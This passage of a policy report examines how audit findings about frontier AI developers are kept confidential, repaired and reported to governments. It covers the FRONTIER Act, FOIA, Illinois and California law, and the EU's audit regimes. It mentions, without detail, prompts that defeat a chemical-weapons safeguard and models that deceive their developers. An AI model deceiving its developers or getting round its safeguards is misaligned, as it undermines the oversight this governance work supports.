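The closest precedent for keeping repaired findings secret is in US accounting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Each inspection report has a public part about failures in particular audits. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises its staff, go in a separate part that starts out secret.

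Under section 104(g)(2) of the Act, the Board can publish the criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. In October 2011 the Board released its criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008, so investors learned about the defects more than three years after the inspectors recorded them. This was the first time the Board had released such criticisms of one of the four largest firms.

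Researchers have studied whether all this improves audits, and the results are mixed:

- DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors recorded more deficiencies at a firm, it later became more willing to report serious weaknesses in its clients' controls. So inspection seems to change behaviour.
- Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that firms lost market share after the Board published their unrepaired defects. The threat of publication therefore has some force.
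- Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found no sign that companies treated the public parts of the reports as a guide to quality when choosing an auditor. They concluded that people knew less about audit firms than under the previous system, in which the firms reviewed each other and published the weaknesses.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the 12-month rule. The rule applied to every inspected firm from the start, so there is no comparison group of firms whose repaired defects became public anyway. The firms in Nagy's study had failed to satisfy the Board and may have been losing clients for other reasons. The rule could be an effective incentive, or firms might have made the same repairs without it.

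The PCAOB's rule would be a poor model for an AI audit. Poor supervision at an accounting firm is embarrassing, but a thief can't use it to break in, so the rule could allow 12 months for repairs. At the illustrative rate of 0.5% a day, a flaw in an AI developer's security would have an 84% chance of being discovered in that time. The PCAOB also keeps the full criticisms and decides for itself whether the firm has repaired them. An AI developer that copied the rule into a private contract would get the same secrecy with no regulator to check its repairs.

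### What a good window would look like

The length should depend on how bad the flaw is and how easily outsiders could find it. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for publication dates, because a severe flaw is no likelier to be found than a mild one. She is right about the likelihood, but Project Zero publishes only flaws of substantial severity, whereas an audit may turn up anything from exposed weights to an outdated organisation chart. A 14% chance of losing the weights is much worse than a 14% chance of someone noticing the chart. A reasonable scale might be:

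| Finding | Time to repair | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A former contractor can copy the weights | One day | The harm is extreme and the repair is easy |
| A known wording defeats a safeguard on chemical weapons | A week for a temporary block, 60 days for a lasting repair | Any customer could find it, but a good repair takes longer |
| The company has no procedure for recording incidents | 90 days | Attackers gain little, and staff need time to change how they work |
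| Managers released a model without a required test | None | The company can change its procedure, but can't undo the release |

The auditor should rate the severity of each finding, and should be pessimistic. The PHP team delayed its repair partly because nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, and CAISI at first thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers. In both cases, the flaws turned out to be serious once somebody tried harder to exploit them.

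Each window also needs an end date that the developer can't postpone on its own. On that date, the auditor finalises the report and marks any unrepaired findings as open. This is much less drastic than what Project Zero does, because finalising an audit report doesn't mean publishing instructions for an attack. The board can read that a safeguard has been failing for 60 days without seeing the wording that defeats it. Since a fixed date is less risky for an auditor than for a software researcher, there is little reason to leave it out. Some findings can't wait that long, which is one reason to have an urgent route to government, such as the 72-hour referral that accompanies corrective action in the FRONTIER Act.

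The auditor should do the retest, with the cost agreed in the original contract so that a developer can't save money by declining it. If the repair is a temporary block, the auditor should keep the finding open until it has tested the lasting repair. When retesting a safeguard, the auditor should attack it with new wording as well as the wording that worked before, since a filter that blocks only the auditor's original examples would pass the old test.

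To preserve the original finding, the auditor can give the board committee a dated copy of the draft on the day it goes to the developer, with security-sensitive details in a separate annex that fewer people can open. Later versions can add corrections and the date of the repair, but can't replace the first one. This would also make it harder for the developer to press for softer wording, because the committee could compare the versions. For readers outside the company, the auditor could borrow from Willis and publish a one-line notice within a week, such as "One severe security finding, reported on 1 March, repair due on 2 March." If the final report then contained no such finding, readers could ask why it was missing.

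## Confidential reports to government

An official who received the auditor's full draft in March could check the explanation if the final report leaves out a finding the auditor announced that month. Customers can ask for an explanation but can't check it. Officials may also be able to order a repair or warn other developers that have the same weakness. However, the developer has to trust a government office with a description of how to steal its model.

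### What to file and who sends it

| Arrangement | What an official can do | What it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone files the full report automatically | Read every finding, compare developers and chase late repairs | One government system holds every developer's weaknesses |
| The developer keeps the full report for inspection on request | Read everything, but only after deciding to ask | Little, unless officials take copies or notes |
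| Someone files only a summary | Notice a change since the last summary and ask about it | Least, though a summary can still mention an unreleased model |

Suppose an audit finds that, for two years, a former contractor's account could still copy the model weights. If reports are filed with the government automatically, an official will read this and may notice that two other developers used the same contractor. If the report stays at the company, officials will learn of the problem only if they ask, and a busy official will probably ask only after something has gone wrong. A summary sent to the government might include "one severe access problem, since repaired", which is enough to prompt a question.

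It also matters who sends the report, because a developer can forward it late, or fix the problems first and then forward a version that omits them. An auditor can prevent this by sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time. But officials would then read it before the developer could correct the auditor's mistakes, and might act on an error such as a misread log. As a compromise, the auditor could give the government a digital fingerprint of the draft on the first day and the full text two weeks later, with the developer's corrections attached. Officials could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered the original draft.

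### The FRONTIER Act's two outside checks

The most detailed US plan for confidential reports to government is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would make outside audits compulsory. It would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to write the detailed rules, license some of the auditors and receive most of the reports. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and larger developers would face more requirements.

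A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Under section 4(c), a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with its published safety framework. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to use a reading room. The report must describe material departures from the framework and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

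"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed verifier (an "independent verification organization" in the bill) under section 5. The verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough by testing whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Brundage and colleagues would call the annual audit verification and the licensed verifier's work evaluation.

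The verifier reports at least every six months, on this timetable:

| Latest day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously |
| 14 | The developer tells the verifier which recommended repairs it has made or intends to make |
| 21 | The verifier signs an opinion on whether those repairs are adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

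The developer gets no time to fix problems before the government sees the findings. It can switch off the contractor's account within the hour, but the Under Secretary already has the original finding. This creates a much better record than a private contract probably would. The process is weakest on day 21, when the verifier can approve repairs that the developer has only planned. The bill sets deadlines for describing repairs but none for finishing them. It leaves the rules on mandatory corrective action to the Under Secretary, who may also order an extra assessment to check whether the developer made the repairs it promised.

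If new information undermines an earlier report, the verifier has seven days to send a supplemental one, or less in an emergency. If the verifier determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days while preparing a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Violating an emergency order can cost up to $10 million a day.

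The 72 hours start when the verifier makes its determination, so a verifier that takes three weeks to decide still complies. The contractor's account might not trigger a referral, since an exposed model is not necessarily about to cause a catastrophe. But if the logs show that someone used the account to copy the weights, the developer has a separate duty to report the theft to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning about it.

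### Who would see the unredacted text

| Document | Under Secretary | US Attorney General | State attorneys general who opt in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual compliance audit | Redacted and unredacted copies | Redacted copy | Redacted copy |
| Licensed verifier's report | Full report automatically, supporting material on request | Redacted copy automatically, the rest on request | Redacted copy under one clause, apparently the full report under another |
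| Quarterly summary of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | Automatically | No provision | On opting in |

The first row is open to interpretation. Section 4(c) has the developer send the Under Secretary a redacted audit report, and gives the Under Secretary access on request to a report that is also redacted. Section 4(f)(2)(C) then requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Together, these clauses seem to require that the Under Secretary receive both versions, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, which the sponsors wrote to explain the bill, mentions sending only the redacted one. A developer could argue that the specific clauses on audits override the general one on redactions.

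The ambiguity about the states is more worrying. Section 5(j) gives them the redacted version of a verifier's report, while section 5(k) lets them opt in to "receive reports pursuant to subsections (f) and (i)", which are the full reports. If each office that holds a report had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the chances were independent, two federal offices would have about a 2% chance of at least one leak. Adding all 50 states would raise that to 41%. The 1% is only an illustration, but each additional office that holds the full reports raises the risk of a leak.

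Section 3(c)(5) requires the Under Secretary to provide "a secure method for submission of assessment reports" and a process for protecting trade secrets, but it doesn't define "secure". The bill restricts access to incident reports and risk summaries to officials with a specific need to know, but it sets no such limit for audit or verification reports, which could be more useful to a thief.

Developers may redact the public versions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms", but must describe and justify the redactions. In a verifier's report, they may redact only what is reasonably necessary, and officials can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad. The annual audit has no such review, so a developer could call a broken safeguard a risk-prevention mechanism and redact the fact that it is broken.

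### The June draft and the bill's prospects

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader one. The broader bill was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. The draft defines an "audit and assessment" as a single review in which one licensed verifier checks a developer's compliance and judges whether its framework is adequate. CAISSI, which the draft calls by its old name, would have analysed the resulting reports.

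The July bill separates the two jobs and doesn't require a licence for the annual audit. This probably makes auditors easier to find, but a very large developer may have to give two outside organisations access to its files instead of one. The July bill also replaces CAISSI with the new Under Secretary. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISSI over three years, while the July bill sets no budget for the Under Secretary's office and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

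The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The June draft included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", while the July bill covers stolen or altered weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. If an auditor finds a prompt that defeats a chemical-weapons safeguard, that would have counted as an incident under the draft but may not under the bill.

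The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of September, the LegiScan record listed no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the Act's supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

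### Public-records requests

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and a journalist or competitor may well ask for an audit report. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information they obtained from someone if it is "privileged or confidential". Most disputes are about what "confidential" means.

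From 1974 the leading standard for confidentiality came from *National Parks v. Morton*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington. Information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. Under that standard, an agency would have struggled to withhold the fact that managers skipped a biosecurity test, because embarrassment isn't competitive harm.

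The same court made an exception for voluntary filings in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review each other's plants and share lessons from incidents. INPO gave the Commission its incident reports on condition that the Commission keep them secret. The reports relied on candid accounts from plant staff, and INPO argued that staff would say less if the public could read the reports.

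A campaign group requested the reports and lost in court by seven votes to four. The court held that information someone gives the government voluntarily is confidential if they would not customarily release it to the public. The campaigners had warned that an agency and an industry could agree to keep filings voluntary so that nobody else would see them. The majority answered that FOIA doesn't require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. That was a fair reading of the statute, but agencies and industries do have an incentive to make such agreements.

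The Supreme Court then discarded the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store in the country received in food-stamp payments. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is required. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

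Suppose one of the six companies in the White House accord voluntarily sends its audit report to CAISSI. Under *Critical Mass*, the agency can withhold the report if the company doesn't normally publish such reports, which it probably doesn't. If the auditor sends the report instead, it's less certain that the agency can withhold it, because the test depends on the supplier's usual practice. METR usually publishes its reviews, so a requester could argue that METR doesn't normally keep such documents secret. A contract that makes the full report confidential would weaken that argument.

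If a law compels the company to file the report, *Argus Leader* applies. The company has to show that it keeps the contents private, and it should get a written promise of confidentiality from the agency. Anything it has already published, such as the summary the FRONTIER Act requires, loses protection. The distinction between voluntary and compulsory filing matters much less than it did before 2019. Embarrassing findings are much easier to withhold because the company no longer has to show competitive harm.

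Requesters can still argue that an agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, agencies have also had to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before they withhold information, and courts disagree about whether this brings back something like the old test for commercial information. But a separate criminal statute forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so an official in doubt will usually withhold the information.

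The FRONTIER Act would add an exemption of its own for verifiers' reports, in section 5(r), but the drafting is careless in three ways:

- It covers material disclosed to the Under Secretary. The copies that go to the Attorney General, and the emergency referrals that go to the Secretary of Commerce, would have to rely on Exemption 4.
- It covers only section 5. The unredacted annual audits that the Under Secretary receives under section 4 would also have to rely on Exemption 4.
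- Since 2009, a new law that exempts records from FOIA has had to cite the paragraph of FOIA that allows such exemptions. Section 5(r) doesn't cite it. A court might still follow the plain words, but the sponsors could fix the problem with one line.

A report that stays on the developer's premises is safer from public records requests. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a document doesn't become an agency record just because an agency has the right to obtain it. Letting officials inspect a report on request therefore protects secrets very well, but if they never inspect it, the public has no agency record to request.

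### California's summaries and Article 78

California already uses the lightest arrangement, in which developers file only a summary. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The FRONTIER Act copies this arrangement but requires the Under Secretary to agree to any schedule other than the default.

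The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and the law exempts them from California's public-records act. An official can learn from a summary that a developer has started using a more dangerous model internally, months before any customer sees it. This is valuable because no public document has to mention such a model. But SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the developer summarises its own assessment. The office, which is best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, then has to judge whether the summary is plausible.

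Congress may end these filings. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in this area. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

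In the European Union, Article 78 of the AI Act covers what developers send to the AI Office, including the Model Report. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and the effectiveness of inspections and audits. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete data once they no longer need it.

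The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the authority to delete old reports, but such a rule would be sensible. Old reports still describe how a company's systems fit together, and deleting them would prevent the authority from leaking them later. The authority should keep a short entry with the dates and severity of each finding, so that it can spot recurring weaknesses.

Article 78 also keeps the exception for revealing misconduct in the EU's trade-secret directive. The EU's general law on access to documents can require disclosure of commercial information when there is an overriding public interest, and Exemption 4 has no equivalent test. A European journalist who learns that a developer skipped a safety test can therefore make a public-interest argument for seeing the document that an American journalist can't, though it would be hard to win.

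### Leaks from the regulator

Officials can leak a report, and one of the best-documented leaks involved plans for audit inspections. The PCAOB keeps secret which of an accounting firm's audits its inspectors will examine. In 2015 KPMG, which had been getting poor inspection results, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Over the next two years other PCAOB insiders supplied more, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the plans to recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

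The scheme ended in early 2017 after a KPMG partner who had received some of the information reported it. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating on internal training exams.

The PCAOB is formally a private body, but it does a regulator's job, and the leak is a warning for AI oversight. The secrets went to the company under inspection, and encryption can't prevent that if an employee with access wants a job there. AI companies pay far more than governments, so the temptation is probably greater. A waiting period before officials may join a company they have overseen would help, though it would make the posts harder to fill.

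Governments can also lose files to hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into an online system run by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, where chemical plants had filed their security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the files, but warned the plants that it was possible. A system that held every frontier developer's unresolved security findings would be a more attractive target.

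The best safeguard is to file less sensitive detail with the government. The Under Secretary can receive the main report automatically and read the most dangerous details in a separate annex that stays with the auditor or the developer, like the annex for the board committee. The FRONTIER Act allows a confidential annex for material kept out of the public version, and the Under Secretary could use the rules on secure submission to keep that material off government servers too.

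### Too few staff, too close to the White House

An agency that receives reports may lack the staff to read them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISSI's director lost the job in April within days of starting. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has also been acting director since then.

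Reading the filings needn't take many people. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would generate at least nine regular filings a year: one audit, two verifiers' reports, two responses and four quarterly summaries. Six such developers would produce 54, which a dozen good specialists could probably handle because outsiders would have done the testing. Licensing the verifiers and following up disputed repairs or emergency referrals take many more people. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

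CAISSI's independence is harder to secure. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISSI.

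In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. ABC News reports that critics fear the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry, though this is still a prediction. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House that wanted to act on a dangerous finding could also move faster than a small office in the Commerce Department.

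Still, the arrangement is poorly suited to confidential reports. When CAISI stopped publishing evaluations of AI systems, people noticed, and by August Congress was asking why. Outsiders would see no change if an office that receives confidential reports stopped reading them, or shelved one because a company's chief executive was on good terms with the president.

The FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve this. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and the bill sets no fixed term. The Attorney General, who could request the full report, also works for the president. State attorneys general don't work for the president, which is the best argument for sending them reports despite the added risk of a leak. A compromise would be to send the full text to two or three states with secure facilities and let the other states rely on those. Congress could also have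 its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office check each year whether the Under Secretary had followed up on the findings. The auditors could do this without publishing any of the findings.

### Findings that officials know about and nobody repairs

Even a well-staffed regulator can know about a problem for more than a year without getting it fixed. US bank examiners record a bank's weaknesses in confidential findings, which federal rules generally forbid the bank to reveal. In November 2021 examiners gave Silicon Valley Bank six findings about its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. The following summer they lowered their rating of its management and began preparing an enforcement agreement. They hadn't finished it when the bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion.

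The bank had 31 open findings by then, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the review that Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published that April. Barr concluded that supervisors hadn't fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and, when they did find problems, hadn't done enough to make it fix them quickly.

Secrecy wasn't the only cause. The bank's public accounts already showed about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, and most depositors didn't react until March. Bank regulators also have a good reason to keep findings secret, since news that a bank is short of cash can start a run. But the case shows that giving the government a full report doesn't ensure that the problem gets fixed, and these supervisors had far more staff and legal power than CAISSI has.

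Private review failed in a similar way in the nuclear industry. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the industry's private reviewer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had criticised the plant's management in private for years without getting results. Rees still credits INPO with making the industry much safer overall, mainly because the companies running the plants knew that an accident at one could ruin all of them. AI developers may feel less of this pressure, since they could also gain customers from a rival's accident.

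The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Its ordinary penalties, up to $1 million a day, apply to developers that refuse access, miss a filing or mislead the Under Secretary, but not to a developer that honestly describes a planned repair and then never makes it. The verifier would have to report the failure within seven days, but the Secretary's power to restrict a model applies only to imminent catastrophes. Congress could close the gap by requiring a repair date for every serious finding and adding missed dates to the list of violations.

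The Under Secretary could also publish how many findings are open at each developer and how old the oldest one is, since a thief couldn't use those numbers to steal a model.

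## Redacted reports and public summaries

The developer or the auditor can inform customers without releasing the full report by publishing a verdict, an assurance level, a summary or a redacted report. Customers would learn less from a count of open findings. They would know that the developer has problems, but not whether those problems would let someone steal its model or are as minor as an out-of-date organisation chart.

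| What the public gets | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | Did the developer meet the criteria? | How closely the auditor looked, and how bad any failure was |
| Assurance level | How closely did the auditor look? | What the auditor found |
| Summary | What were the main problems, and has the developer repaired them? | What the writer of the summary left out |
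| Redacted report | How did the auditor reach each conclusion, and what could it not check? | Whatever is under the cuts |

A single pass-or-fail verdict is nearly useless when an audit covers dozens of duties. The best evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services with published reports received negative opinions, even though 79% of the auditors' opinions on individual duties were positive, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the first round, Apple's App Store complied with 77 of its 81 applicable duties and Booking.com with 33 of 80, according to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), so both would have failed under a single verdict.

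Readers can tell from an assurance level such as AAL-2 that the auditor sampled the logs, but not whether the auditor found the contractor's account. The level is much more informative when published with a verdict.

A summary could mention the account in one sentence. But if the developer writes the summary, readers can't tell what the developer left out. Readers of a redacted report can see where text is missing if the developer marks the gaps.

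### The Illinois audit law

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Some duties begin on 1 January 2027, but developers don't need an auditor until 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company whose models stay under the computing threshold does not need an auditor, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models are.

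Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company secures unreleased model weights. Section 10 of the Act contains these requirements, and the auditor checks compliance only with that section, although the law firm Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole Act. Section 10 doesn't include the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, so the auditor could ignore both.

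The auditor therefore mostly checks whether the company follows its own rules. If the framework requires access to end on the day a worker leaves, the auditor should report the contractor's account as a violation. If the framework doesn't cover departing workers, the account might appear only in the auditor's assessment of internal controls, or not at all.

The rules on financial independence match those for the FRONTIER Act's annual audit. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The Act doesn't mention interviews or access to the company's systems.

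In return, the company may impose security conditions to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can restrict note-taking and stop the auditor from copying, keeping or removing material. It can also require the auditor to work on the company's premises and keep what the auditor sees confidential. The Act does not tie the strictness of a condition to the sensitivity of the material, so a company could try to impose these conditions even on an email about a skipped safety test.

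The report must contain:

- whether the company has substantially complied with section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation and any recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff in charge
- a list of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
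- the method, and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must keep the unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The 30 days begin only after the auditor delivers a final version, because the Act doesn't regulate drafts.

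The company may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. "Confidential business information" is a permitted reason for imposing conditions on the auditor, but it isn't a listed reason for redacting the report. A company can therefore require the auditor to keep confidential an email showing that a manager skipped a safety test, but it would struggle to justify removing the skipped test from the published report. The company must also describe what kind of material it redacted and justify the redactions, as far as the need for secrecy allows.

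A company that doesn't publish a compliant report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for each later violation. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. That ban presumably covers the company's summary of its own audit.

### What Illinois officials receive

Law firms disagree about whether Illinois receives the full audit report. Cooley writes that the developer must publish a redacted version and "provide the audit report" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, which seems to mean the full report. Levi and colleagues, Wilson Sonsini, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* all say the state receives the redacted version.

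The statute supports the majority. Section 10(d)(4) requires the developer to "transmit a copy of the redacted report" to both offices. The offices may then ask for access to the auditor's report, but only "with redactions" made on the same grounds as in the public version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that no provision explicitly gives any state body a right to the unredacted text.

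Legislators had considered a stronger rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have let officials read the report on request, with cuts only where federal law required them. Eight days later, a replacement *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) let the developer make its own cuts in that copy too. The replacement also exempted any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests. Illinois has no stated right to receive an unredacted report, but the exemption would still be useful if a developer volunteered one or the attorney general obtained one in a lawsuit.

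Nobody in government routinely checks the redactions. Only the attorney general can sue over an improper redaction, but the attorney general sees the same redacted version as the public. Incident reports don't solve this problem, because the theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury.

The state could have limited the risk of leaks by sending an official to read the full report on the developer's premises, under the same conditions as the auditor.

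### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU lets platforms remove information from the public version of an audit report but requires them to give regulators the complete report. These rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor must describe what it examined, its method and its main findings, and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend changes and a timeframe for making them, according to the text of the law in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

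The platform publishes the report within three months of receiving it, along with an audit implementation report that responds to the recommendations. The platform may refuse a recommendation, but it has to explain why.

The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* lists four grounds for a cut. A platform may remove information that might reveal confidential information about itself or its users, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. To count as confidential, information has to meet three conditions:

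1. Only a limited number of people know it.
2. Disclosing it would be liable to cause serious harm.
3. The interest at stake objectively deserves protection, after weighing it against the public interest in publication.

Many attempts to hide an embarrassing finding would fail the third condition. A platform might be able to show that it would lose customers if they learned it had skipped a safety test, but it would also have to explain why protecting its sales matters more than protecting those customers.

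| | Illinois act | Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for publishing | 30 days after the company receives the report | Three months after the company receives the report |
| Who gets the full text | The company | The company, the Commission and a national regulator |
| Who sees the reasons for cuts | Everyone, in general terms | Regulators, for each cut |
| Who can check a cut | Nobody, unless the full text comes out some other way | Regulators, by comparing the two versions |
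| Response to recommendations | Not required | A published implementation report |

The European Commission doesn't accept generic reasons for redactions or a claim that a whole report is confidential. It may treat an unjustified cut as a breach of the Digital Services Act, which carries penalties of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Where absolutely necessary, a platform may paraphrase a passage. Paraphrasing can preserve more of the meaning than blacking out the text, but readers won't know the passage was changed unless the platform marks it.

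### What researchers found in the published audits

Researchers who read the first 19 audits, published in late 2024, complained mainly that the auditing was thin. TikTok and X did black out blocks of text in their own risk assessments, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024). But restoring redacted text would not give regulators information about anything the auditors had never examined.

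Zornetta's figures imply that the auditors reached no verdict on 110 of about 1,300 duties. In 53 of these cases, the Commission was already investigating the platform. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, describes how the accounting firm EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook on the grounds that the Commission might have contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no legal basis for such gaps, and they occur where readers most want an independent opinion.

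The criteria also often lacked detail. EY's report on Facebook repeated the text of the law and, where one existed, Facebook's own definition of its terms. Holznagel found no case in which EY called such a definition inadequate. Accounts of testing were vague. For one duty, EY reported inspecting a submission and confirming that the sender got a receipt, but did not say whether it had tried different kinds of users or input. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design and operation of the platforms' algorithms.

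Still, the reports revealed details that a company might have claimed were confidential. For example, Facebook interprets "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours, and seven infringements in a year lead to a 24-hour block. The published verdicts on each duty also let KPMG calculate that 43% of the second-round reports were negative on the rule that a platform must promptly tell people its decision on content they reported.

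Comparing platforms is harder, and Zornetta calls it virtually impossible, because the audits covered different periods and used different methods. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that the reports on eight platforms varied significantly in how they documented the same duty on labelling influencers' paid content. Even the number of failures is uncertain. According to Compact, every first-round audit except Wikipedia's included a negative conclusion, while Zornetta lists a "not compliant" duty for only eight of the 19 services. The counts probably differ because Zornetta counts "partly compliant" duties separately, but people reading the same documents should reach more similar counts.

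Three firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X hired FTI Consulting, which gave opinions despite the Commission's investigation. FTI was the only auditor to issue negative opinions on how a platform assesses and reduces the risks it poses to society. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X refused FTI's recommendations on assessing and reducing those risks in its implementation report, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusions where the Commission was investigating.

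Albert concludes that the audits currently add little to enforcing these duties. That seems right, but X had to publish its documents, so outsiders could read the criticism and the refusal, and then see the next auditor's silence. FTI also made at least one doubtful finding, that X was giving researchers the access to public data that the law requires, which contradicted the Commission's preliminary charges.

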